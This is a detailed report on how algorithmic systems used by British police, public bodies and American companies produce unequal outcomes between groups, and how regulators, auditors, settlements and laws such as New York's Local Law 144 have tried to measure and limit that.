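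The forces could foresee the disparity but had little data to measure it before launch, whereas afterwards they could measure it easily. They had promised monthly checks by supervisors and quarterly reviews by scrutiny boards. If officers had scanned the same number of people each quarter, a board would have seen about 16 ethnic minority people among 68, when the arrest figures would suggest seven or eight. A number that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

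South Wales Police now accepts that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and says it is reviewing its approach. It points out that the number of searches is small and that each one depends on the circumstances. The practice is spreading. In November 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling handheld scans in London.

### A system's decisions shape its next data

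A feedback loop, like the one alleged in the Home Office's visa tool, can preserve or increase an initial imbalance between groups, depending on how officials use the results.

Suppose two groups are the same size and commit fraud equally often, but an office carries out 60% of its checks on group A. It will find about 60% of its fraud cases there. If it divides each year's checks in proportion to the frauds it found the year before, group A will keep getting about 60% of the checks, so the imbalance will persist without growing.

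Many systems concentrate checks on whoever appears riskiest, which can make the imbalance grow. If the office divided its checks in proportion to the square of the number of frauds it found in each group, group A's share of checks would rise from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even though nothing about the two groups had changed.

The office could break this loop by dividing the number of frauds it found in each group by the number of checks it made on that group. The rate would then be the same in both groups, as long as the office had chosen people within each group in a similar way. Random checks are useful partly because they make this comparison possible.

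The handheld scans in South Wales involve another kind of loop, in which arrests add to the photographs that officers search. The system copies custody photographs into the search database, and South Wales Police and Gwent Police had cut the delay to ten minutes. Someone arrested after a match, whether correct or mistaken, will therefore have another photograph in the database and may be more likely to appear in later results. The forces also acknowledged that they might be holding some custody images unlawfully.

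This describes how the loop works, but the 2025 figures don't show how much it contributed to the disparity. The welfare and immigration cases don't provide a measurement either.

Assessors can predict a feedback loop by tracing where the system's future data will come from. They can also simulate the loop, as in the fraud example, but the result depends on assumptions about how staff will respond. They can measure the real effect only after at least one round of decisions and new data.

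### A setting or version changes

Public bodies can change how a system affects different groups without replacing it. In 2024, after the lobbying that Wilding and Boffey uncovered, police chiefs reversed the increase in the national database's threshold. False matches for women and Black people rose again, although the software was the same. Changes like this are the easiest to assess in advance, because the body decides when to make them and a laboratory can test several settings at once.

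A supplier's update is harder to deal with because it can change the scores themselves. Suppose a face search has a threshold of 0.66, and the closest wrong match for a typical person scores 0.60 in one group and 0.62 in another, so neither produces a false candidate. If an update adds 0.05 to the second group's scores only, its typical score rises to 0.67 and the search starts returning wrong candidates for that group. The threshold is still 0.66, so a reader of the old assessment would notice no difference.

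A test result therefore applies to a particular version and setting. If an assessment names both, as Immigration Enforcement's did for Holyhead, readers can check whether the test evidence is for the same product. They still need to find out whether the supplier has changed anything since.

Even the basic settings can be unclear. South Wales Police and Gwent Police wrote in one part of their legal document that the handheld app would always show the officer six possible matches. Elsewhere they wrote that it would show at most six, and none if no picture scored above 0.66. Always showing six would amount to having no threshold, although the laboratory had recommended one.

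The forces did plan to monitor scores during the pilot and check whether 0.66 remained suitable. This could reveal, for example, that matches had become less reliable in poor light. But the app deletes each photograph after the search, so the forces could not run the same photographs through a new version and compare the results. They would need a separate set of test photographs for that.

Before launch, a public body can foresee updates from its supplier and require notice of them in the contract, but it cannot measure the effect of an update that does not exist yet.

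### Language models add prompts and tasks

Language models, which generate text from written instructions called prompts, have more parts that can change. A council might introduce one to summarise social workers' notes. Staff might later use it to draft letters or suggest which cases are urgent, and each might word the prompt differently. Two versions of a model, five tasks and ten prompts for each task make 100 combinations to test.

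The harm can also be harder to count than a false match. A summary might describe the same difficulty as serious for a man and mild for a woman, which could affect the help each receives. Counting factual errors would not detect this if neither summary contained an obvious one.

Testers can look for bias in a model's summaries of case notes by making two copies of the same notes that differ only in the details that indicate the person's sex or ethnicity, then comparing the summaries. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, testers need to repeat each comparison many times. Otherwise they could mistake random variation for bias, or miss a small but consistent difference.

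This explains how a disparity could arise, but is not evidence that a particular public service has one. Before launch, a council can run such a test on the prompts and tasks it has already chosen, but not on prompts its staff have yet to write. To test every prompt in use, it would have to restrict staff to a fixed set and retest whenever it changes the set or the model.

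## What auditors and regulators find when they look

A public body can measure many disparities only after launch, and it may not be keen to publish the results. An outside authority could measure them itself, or at least check that the body has done so. Several British authorities can look into an AI system that the police or a government department already uses:

| Authority | What it oversees | How it gets information | What it can do about a problem |
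|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | The equality duty and the ban on discrimination | Assessments, inquiries and investigations | Serve a compliance notice, then apply for a court order |
| ICO | The use of personal data | Audits, by consent or by compulsory notice | Issue reprimands, enforcement notices and fines |
| HMICFRS | Police forces in England and Wales | Inspections | Publish findings and recommendations |
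| National Audit Office | Central government spending | A legal right to see departments' records | Report to Parliament |

The public first learned of DWP's fraud model from the National Audit Office. In November 2026, HMICFRS found that some investigators misunderstood face-search results. But only the EHRC and the ICO can order a public body to change what it does.

### The equality regulator's powers

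Section 31 of the Equality Act 2006 (*Part 1 The Commission for Equality and Human Rights*) lets the EHRC assess whether, and how well, a body has complied with the equality duty. According to the EHRC, it can start an assessment without suspecting a breach, and it can demand evidence. This is useful for AI, because there may be no grounds for suspicion until somebody has seen the data. By contrast, the EHRC must already suspect unlawful discrimination before it can open an investigation into it.

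If the EHRC thinks a body has breached the duty, section 32 lets it serve a compliance notice. The body then has 28 days to explain in writing what it has done or plans to do. The EHRC could therefore ask a police force for its error rates by group even if nobody had complained. It could probably order the force to investigate bias properly, but not to stop using a system merely because the errors were unequal, since the duty does not require a particular outcome.

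The EHRC appears never to have used either power on an algorithm. One of its most prominent assessments, published in May 2012, examined how the Treasury had considered equality in the 2010 Spending Review.

The EHRC has recently preferred legally binding agreements. *EHRC reminds departments of equality duties* (Markson, 2025) describes one with the Home Office, over "hostile environment" immigration measures, and one with the Welsh Government. The Welsh Government had failed to consider equality properly when it stopped funding some free school meals, and had not carried out or published impact assessments for many policies. The EHRC first raised its concerns in 2020, reached the agreement in November 2025 and expects the Welsh Government to finish the work by November 2027. A police force could change its facial recognition software several times during a process that takes about seven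 years.

In August 2025 the EHRC also got permission to intervene in the court case against the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy, as Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports. The EHRC sided with the claimants, who lost.

### What became of the promised monitoring

In 2022 the EHRC announced that it would monitor public bodies' use of AI for the first time. It planned to work with 30 local authorities and other bodies in England and Scotland for several months and report its first findings early in 2023, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI*. One concern was that automated systems were wrongly flagging certain families as fraud risks.

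In June 2023 the EHRC briefly described the findings of its research with local authorities in the notes to a press release, which appears in WiredGov's *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023). Some councils used AI to identify benefit fraud or estimate the risk of homelessness. The EHRC found some good practice but said other councils could do more to prevent discrimination. A lack of transparency about how the systems worked also made it harder for councils to consider their effects on equality.

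The notes included no council names or figures. The EHRC later published case studies of good practice in local authorities, which it lists in *AI and equality law*, its slides for the Discrimination Law Association. The case studies may help a council that wants to improve, but they leave out the councils that did badly.

The project could have shown what share of public bodies have tested their AI systems for differences between groups, which is still unknown. Thirty bodies would have been enough for a rough estimate. If the EHRC had chosen the 30 at random and six had test results, for example, the 95% confidence interval for all public bodies would have run from about 10% to 37%.

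### The Information Commissioner's police audits

The ICO has published more about the systems it examined. Its first audit of police facial recognition, in August 2025, covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police. The scope, which the ICO agreed with the forces beforehand, included whether the technology was necessary and proportionate and whether its design met expectations on fairness and accuracy.

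The auditors found "a high level of assurance" that the forces' procedures complied with data protection law. The forces had mapped how data moved through their systems, could show that they had obtained images lawfully, and had trained staff to review matches. According to Computer Weekly, the auditors made 17 recommendations, two of them high priority, but the published summary did not explain what the forces had to change.

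The ICO later audited other forces, including Leicestershire Police and, with its consent, Essex Police (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026). In August 2026 it published a report on five forces. The auditors had made 107 recommendations, about 21 per force, and the forces accepted or partially accepted all of them (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). A separate audit of the Metropolitan Police produced another 29.

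The ICO wanted the five forces to improve in several areas:

- senior oversight, and training for staff who use facial recognition;
- records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it;
- the sources of images for retrospective searches, and how long forces keep them;
- checks that systems are accurate, and steps to reduce unfairness or bias.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective use. Emily Keaney of the ICO said there was some good practice but that "significant improvements are still needed".

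The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how much discrimination there is. Some concern best practice rather than breaches of the law, and a recommendation can address a gap in staff training as well as a missing bias test.

The auditors looked at whether police forces had checked accuracy and dealt with the risk of bias, but there is no sign that the auditors measured error rates by group themselves. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) leaves testing to the forces, all of which it says should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, whether these come from the design, the training data or the make-up of a watchlist.

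### Why an audit can miss a biased system

Auditors arrived at Essex Police in November 2025, after the force had already paused its facial recognition cameras, Computer Weekly reports. They noted that the force had referred the risks of bias and inaccuracy to a working group and a strategic board. They gave the force "reasonable" assurance on live facial recognition and "high" assurance on retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

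The audit helped by making the pause public. Without the Cambridge study, the ICO's auditors might have noticed that a test was missing, but they would not have found the racial gap.

The face search on the Police National Database is a more worrying example. Police chiefs had known for almost a year that it was biased when the ICO published its audit of the two Welsh forces, which covered retrospective facial recognition, but the ICO did not know. The audit may not have examined searches of the national database, and nobody had shown the auditors the test results. Without those results, they could have found the bias only by testing the software or asking the laboratory directly.

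An audit of procedures and an audit of outcomes can reach opposite conclusions about the same police force. Suppose one force tests its cameras every three months, finds that false matches are ten times as common for Black people as for white people, and reports this to a board that is considering what to do. Another force has never tested its cameras and keeps poor records, but its software produces false matches at the same rate for both groups. The first force would do better in an audit of procedures, even though Black people are worse off there.

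Checking procedures is still worthwhile. The second force is relying on luck and would not notice if an update made its software biased. The first force at least has the information it needs to fix the problem. But an auditor who checks only procedures should not suggest to the public that a system is fair.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch central government's spending and performance, took a more systematic approach. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it checked every algorithm against the same framework, published a year earlier. The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access rights, and ethics. This let the auditors compare a simple set of rules for handling applications with a more complex police system.

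Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not adequately checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely to occur. The agency responsible for identity data used an outside supplier's software to assess passport photographs and could not properly verify its quality, which could lead to discrimination.

The auditors chose algorithms that had a substantial effect on people or businesses, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. An algorithm could also fail without having discriminated, for example because too many employees had access to it.

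The Dutch results are easier to interpret than the ICO's because they are based on a fixed framework. Three algorithms passed and six failed, and readers can look up the requirements. The ICO's 107 recommendations don't show how many forces fell below an acceptable standard. But the Dutch framework also deals mainly with how well an organisation controls its risks, so an algorithm can pass and still have unequal error rates.

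The Court of Audit's later survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems in 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register. The survey relied on what organisations reported, so it covered far more systems than the earlier audit but in much less depth.

Another Dutch investigation did measure outcomes. The student finance agency, DUO, had used a risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud involving grants for living away from home. The profile used a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. DUO did not record students' ethnic background, so in 2024 the nonprofit Algorithm Audit used aggregate figures on their migration background from the national statistics office. It found that students with a non-European migration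 background were over-represented among those DUO selected.

None of the three variables in DUO's profile is an obvious substitute for ethnicity, so someone reading its documents could easily have missed the disparity. The investigators also overcame the obstacle that led DWP not to analyse its fraud model by ethnicity, without having to give DUO any individual student's background.

### The evidence American investigators relied on

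In the United States, investigators and claimants have more often tried to prove that a particular algorithm discriminated. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analysed 15 civil actions, including government enforcement, private lawsuits and complaints to regulators. The list comes from searches of legal databases and the wider web, but American records are too scattered for it to be complete.

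Only one of the 15 cases was against a public body, New York's parole board. By May 2025, seven were listed as settled, five were pending, one had been closed, one had been dismissed, and one had ended without a finding of unlawful discrimination. A company can settle without admitting anything, so the settlements do not show how many of the algorithms were biased.

The evidence differed widely between cases:

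| Case | Allegation | Evidence or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Credit decisions disadvantaged women | Statistical analysis of lending decisions, and the reasons for individual ones | State regulator found no unlawful discrimination |
| Rite Aid | Facial recognition falsely flagged shoppers, especially women and ethnic minorities | Alert records | Five-year ban on using facial recognition |
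| Meta | Delivery of housing adverts was skewed by race and sex | Differences between people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it | New system to reduce the differences, and a $115,054 penalty |
| SafeRent | Tenant scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers | Use of credit scores, and failure to account for rent that vouchers guaranteed | $2.28 million settlement and changes to the scoring |

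In the Rite Aid case, the system generated more than 900 alerts in five days for a single picture. Most must have been false, because one person could hardly have visited that many times. An investigator could see this from the company's logs without identifying any shopper. The alerts showed that the system was unreliable, but did not by themselves show that its errors affected one group more than others.

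The New York regulator used regression analysis, a statistical method, to estimate whether men and women with similar finances received different Apple Card decisions. The results of such an analysis depend heavily on which factors are held constant. The claimants against SafeRent argued that Black and Hispanic applicants tended to have lower credit scores because of past disadvantage. Comparing only people with the same credit score would have hidden that effect.

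Missing data was a common obstacle. Allstate, an insurer accused of charging ethnic minority customers too much, did not record their race, so it could not notify potential members of the class action. Meta's settlement dealt with the same problem by using a method that estimates race from surnames and addresses. For one person, the calculation is:

probability of a group, given surname and area ∝ probability of the group given surname × probability of living in the area given the group

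Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and 0.10% of Black people and 0.02% of white people live in a certain district. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.060% for Black people and 0.008% for white people, so a person with that surname in that district has an 88% chance of being Black. Investigators can use these probabilities to estimate error rates across thousands of people without assigning a race to anyone. But errors in the estimates can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is, which the other side can challenge in court.

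Chien and colleagues point out that American agencies and claimants can compel companies to disclose data, but often receive incomplete or inconsistent records. Laws that require companies to publish data in advance can help. In a case against Navy Federal Credit Union, claimants cited research based on mortgage data that lenders must report, so they could look for a disparity before they had access to the credit union's own systems.

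### Why regulators rely on recommendations

British regulators say they lack money. Local Government Lawyer reports that the EHRC asked for significantly more funding in 2023 and said, in its response to the government's plans for regulating AI, that it had received no additional resources for the work. Witnesses from the EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom appeared before a parliamentary committee in February 2026. Computer Weekly noted in its report of the session that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it.

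Testing would be expensive. Suppose a system's false positive rate is 1% for one group and 2% for another. A regulator would need to test about 2,300 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Essex's street test had 188 participants in all. A regulator could save money by requiring a public body to run the test and then checking the method and a sample of the data.

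Recommendations can also reach more organisations than a single legal case. The ICO intends its findings to guide every force that uses facial recognition, and is working with the NPCC to apply them across England and Wales. A force that has consented to an audit may also be more open about its problems than one preparing to defend a court case. After its agreement with the EHRC, the Home Office trained all its staff on the equality duty and made senior officials clearly responsible for complying with it.

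These are changes in procedure, though, and nobody has shown that they reduced discrimination by an AI system. A force may also accept a recommendation without carrying it out, or accept it only partially and leave out the hardest part. The ICO could check for this by returning to the same forces and publishing what they had changed.

Regulators also hope that the threat of enforcement will encourage bodies to comply. In 2025 the EHRC told 15 government departments that it would monitor their compliance, hoping to avoid legal action. This may work, but the EHRC has never taken action over an algorithm, so departments have little reason to fear it.

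The ICO has used stronger powers in other cases. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to the data-sharing platform Auror. A data leak is easier to act on than a difference in error rates, because the law sets no maximum for such a difference and the regulator would have to measure it first.

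### What the critics say

Critics argue that regulators are too close to the bodies they oversee and publish too little. After the first police audit, Computer Weekly asked the ICO to detail its recommendations and explain how it had checked that watchlists contained no unlawfully held custody images, but got no answer. Chris Pounder, a data protection trainer, complained that the ICO "sits on the fence" and should have joined the court case against the Metropolitan Police, as the EHRC had. An ICO spokesperson replied that the ICO had supported Edward Bridges in his case and had previously investigated police facial recognition.

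In Scotland, critics object to the equality duty as a whole. In a joint statement of 24 November 2026, Engender and other equality organisations say that senior leaders face "no consequences for inaction" and that bodies are unlikely to act unless somebody holds them to account. They want more prescriptive regulations, stronger enforcement and more training.

The statement does not mention AI, but the EHRC's record on algorithms fits the complaint about weak enforcement. The organisations also demand that public bodies collect and use data on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Without such data, an auditor testing for bias could miss a problem like the one in the national face search, where false matches were far more common for Black women than for Black men.

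## What laws that prescribe bias testing have achieved

The Scottish organisations that criticised the equality duty want regulations that leave public bodies less choice. Some laws and settlements in other countries already limit choice in this way. They prescribe a statistic, a target or a written assessment, or make organisations face examiners who expect to see test results. Most apply to companies, so they are only a rough guide to how similar rules would work in a council or a police force.

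| Rule | Trigger | What to measure | Who tests | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Using software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion | Selection rates by sex and race | An independent auditor, every year | A summary on the employer's website | No consequence under this law |
| Meta's 2022 settlement | Showing housing adverts | Gap between the eligible audience and the actual one | Meta, with an outside reviewer checking its sums | The reviewer's reports | Breach of a court-supervised settlement |
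| US fair lending law | Lending to consumers | No set statistic | The lender, under examination by supervisors | Mortgage data, but not the tests | The lender must justify the gap or reduce it |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law (repealed) | Using AI in important decisions, such as hiring | Risk of discrimination, with no set statistic | The organisation using the system | A general statement about its systems | Report to the state's attorney general |
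| EU AI Act (postponed) | First use of certain high-risk systems | Risks to people's rights, with no set statistic | The organisation using the system | A summary from most public authorities | Suspend the system if it puts rights at risk |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

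The auditor works out the share of applicants whom the tool puts through to the next stage, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 950 people whose race the employer knows:

| Group | Applicants | Put through | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
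|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Asian | 150 | 57 | 38% | 0.76 |

The ratio for Asian applicants is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish this table and keep using the tool. A rejected Asian applicant could cite the figures in an ordinary discrimination claim, but the employer could try to justify the gap.

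The impact ratio can make a gap look small when a tool rejects few people. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, although the tool rejects women five times as often as men. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people.

Some tools score each applicant, and the employer sets the cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a good result even if one group were almost absent from that 5%.

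### What the audits contained

Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, but they could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several may have nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

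Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for more audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies, while more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Not all of that software would fall under the law, but the difference is very large.

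In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Their 13 reports contained 386 ratios, so the remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for every report to include a low one.

All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing racial groups, or combinations of race and sex, rather than men with women as a whole. This supports the law's requirement to report combinations. However, auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

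Missing data caused a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that another 100 people in the example above had not given their race. The possible selection rates for a group then run between these limits:

- lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)
- highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

If all 100 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

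Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits. At worst, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, but that assumes all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. If they had the same racial mix as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

The audits may also reveal little about the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several companies that use the same tool, and reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling can hide a gap that affects only some jobs, such as the better-paid ones in Barcelona.

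Auditors can use invented test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. Some of these audits used a random number generator to score fictional applicants. Random scores tend to come out equal across groups whatever the real tool does.

There is no good evidence that the law has made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 with a report for 2024. Some of the later reports reused data from the same period, and others covered different data, so a change in the ratio might not be due to the tool. Employers also tended to post new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier figures.

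### Why employers had little to fear

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a penalty of $500 to $1,500 for each violation after the first, and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe roughly $125,000 to $375,000.

But the city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's account of that audit, the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

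The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including better training, proper routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

An employer with a poor result therefore had a reason not to publish it, because publishing would give rejected applicants evidence and withholding it carried little risk. That risk may increase. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. Its priorities include algorithmic decisions, but also pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions.

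### Meta's numerical target

Unlike New York's law, Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice had a pass mark. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose who is eligible to see an advert, and Meta's algorithms decide which of those people actually see it. The settlement limits the difference between the two audiences, which it calls the "variance":

variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

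Both shares count impressions, the number of times adverts appear to users. A group's eligible share is its share of all the adverts that eligible people saw in the past 30 days. Suppose Black, Hispanic, white and other users have eligible shares of 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, but receive 30%, 22%, 40% and 8% of the impressions for one advert. The differences are 10, 2, 10 and 2 percentage points, which add up to 24. The variance is half of that, 12%, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move to other groups to make the shares match.

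For housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep these proportions within the limits:

| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---:|---:|
| By sex | 91.7% of adverts | 84.5% of adverts |
| By estimated race | 81.0% of adverts | 61.0% of adverts |

Meta meets the targets by adjusting bids. When a user opens the app, adverts compete in an automatic auction. Each advert's value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. If an advert has reached too few men, for example, the system can raise that advert's bids for users who are likely to improve the balance. Advertisers do not see these adjustments.

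Every four months Meta sends totals for each advert to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. Meta pays the reviewer, though the Department of Justice has to approve the choice. The reviewer has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no adverts of its own, so it can check Meta's arithmetic but can do little to check the underlying figures. Liu notes that the settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026.

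### Whether meeting the target reduced harm

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying adverts. They ran two copies of each advert, each for a day on a $20 budget, and labelled only one copy as a housing advert so that Meta would apply the correction to it. The adverts were actually for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta might have rejected unlabelled housing adverts.

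The correction worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected adverts. This method makes the corrected adverts look close to the target on average. But adverts expected to attract different groups, such as those for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women, reached similar audiences after the correction, which is good evidence that it had an effect.

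On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. The group that had been missing out did not necessarily gain. For the hair product, Imana and colleagues made three comparisons by race and three by sex. In four of the six, fewer people in both groups saw the corrected advert, which researchers call levelling down.

The target reduced the skew in who saw the adverts, but the experiment gives little reason to think that more people learned about housing as a result. The experiment could not measure whether anyone found a home. The tests were also small, and the effect might differ in real housing campaigns with large budgets.

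Part of the problem is that the target counts impressions rather than people. If 500 men each see an advert for a flat once and 100 women each see it five times, the advert counts as perfectly balanced, even though five times as many men have seen it. The target also gives every advert above the minimum size equal weight. The 10% limit for race allows 19% of these adverts to be left out. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political adverts that leaving out the largest 19% could exempt 79% of all impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this.

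Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where no public target applied. The researchers tested this extension by relabelling the hair-product advert. Black users received 43–44% of its impressions when it was labelled as a housing advert, but 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, not far below the 60–65% they received without any correction.

Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the ad budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this usually reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did. Advertisers would rarely know enough about their audience to split the budget this way, so Meta would have to do it for them. The experiment still suggests that Meta could have corrected the skew without reaching fewer people.

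### How American lenders test their models

Lenders in the United States have used statistical models for decades, and the law has barred them from discriminating for about 50 years. It covers both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, but prescribes no metric for measuring them. Unlike most other American discrimination law, it lets government examiners inspect a lender regularly, even if nobody has complained.

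Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about what lenders do in practice. Everyone who worked for a lender under these laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. The usual process goes roughly as follows:

1. The team rates the model's risk. One that decides who gets a loan receives more scrutiny than one that has little effect on customers.
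2. It reviews each variable, looking for protected characteristics and proxies. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of what a model may use.
3. For the riskiest models, it compares results between groups, often with a ratio like the one in New York.
4. If it finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory model that predicts almost as well.

For loans other than mortgages, lenders generally don't ask borrowers their race. They estimate it from surnames and addresses, using the same method as Meta. Federal regulators had indicated that this was acceptable, and many lenders adopted it. Regulators gave no similar guidance on disability. One engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex because lenders believed that this satisfied the regulators.

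The tests vary widely. One lender compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rate, and considers the model low risk if it would not widen the existing gap. This is a weak test of fairness because past defaults may partly reflect worse loan terms. Another lender often did not test ordinary models, because it was confident it could justify using standard credit data.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

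The most common method is to remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. Suppose a model approves 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The lender removes each of its 40 variables in turn, which produces 40 alternative models. If one of them raises the ratio to 0.78 and predicts defaults almost as well as the original, the lender can switch to it.

This method suits simple models. In a complex model, several variables may carry the same information, so when the lender removes one, the model relies on another and the gap does not change. Testing every pair of 40 variables would take 780 models, and testing larger combinations would take many more. A few lenders generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. How long a search must be to prove anything is a separate statistical question.

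Most of the arguments are about how much performance to give up for a fairer model. Some lenders accept no loss. One interviewee described modellers who would treat a change of 0.000001 in a measure of predictive accuracy as meaningful. Another pointed out that some lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives make the final decision and can reject the fairer model if they are willing to take the legal risk.

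Many lenders also do not let modellers see data on race, because they fear that using it would itself be unlawful discrimination. An engineer said that modellers could not see the results of a failed test and "would just be told to change the model". One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias checker but limits how often they can run it, so that they cannot infer race by trial and error. Black and colleagues think lenders exaggerate the legal risk, and say that fear of it pushes lenders towards less effective methods.

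### What supervisors added, and what their retreat removes

Interviewees said examinations influenced their work more than the risk of a lawsuit did. A lawyer at one lender said the team documented its searches for fairer models mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam". One interviewee had not seen regular bias testing in insurance and expected none unless the law required it.

Lenders probably provide the clearest contrast with the employers in New York. The employers had a precise metric but almost no inspection, and few published anything, while lenders had vague instructions but regular inspections, and built permanent teams. Other differences could also explain these results, since lending law is much older and banks are used to supervision.

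Inspection also encouraged some lenders to defend the model they already had. They wrote memos explaining why a disparity was necessary for the business, and some wanted only a "credible performance" of searching for a better model. The study did not measure whether the work narrowed racial gaps in lending. It included no smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have overstated their own efforts.

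The federal government has since withdrawn much of the pressure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, first said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. President Trump then suggested in an executive order that liability for disparate impact "violates our Constitution". After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the bureau removed disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit.

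The bureau cannot repeal the underlying statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which courts have consistently read as covering disparate impact. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including Massachusetts, said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the president nor federal agencies could rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that state laws against disparate impact also remained in force.

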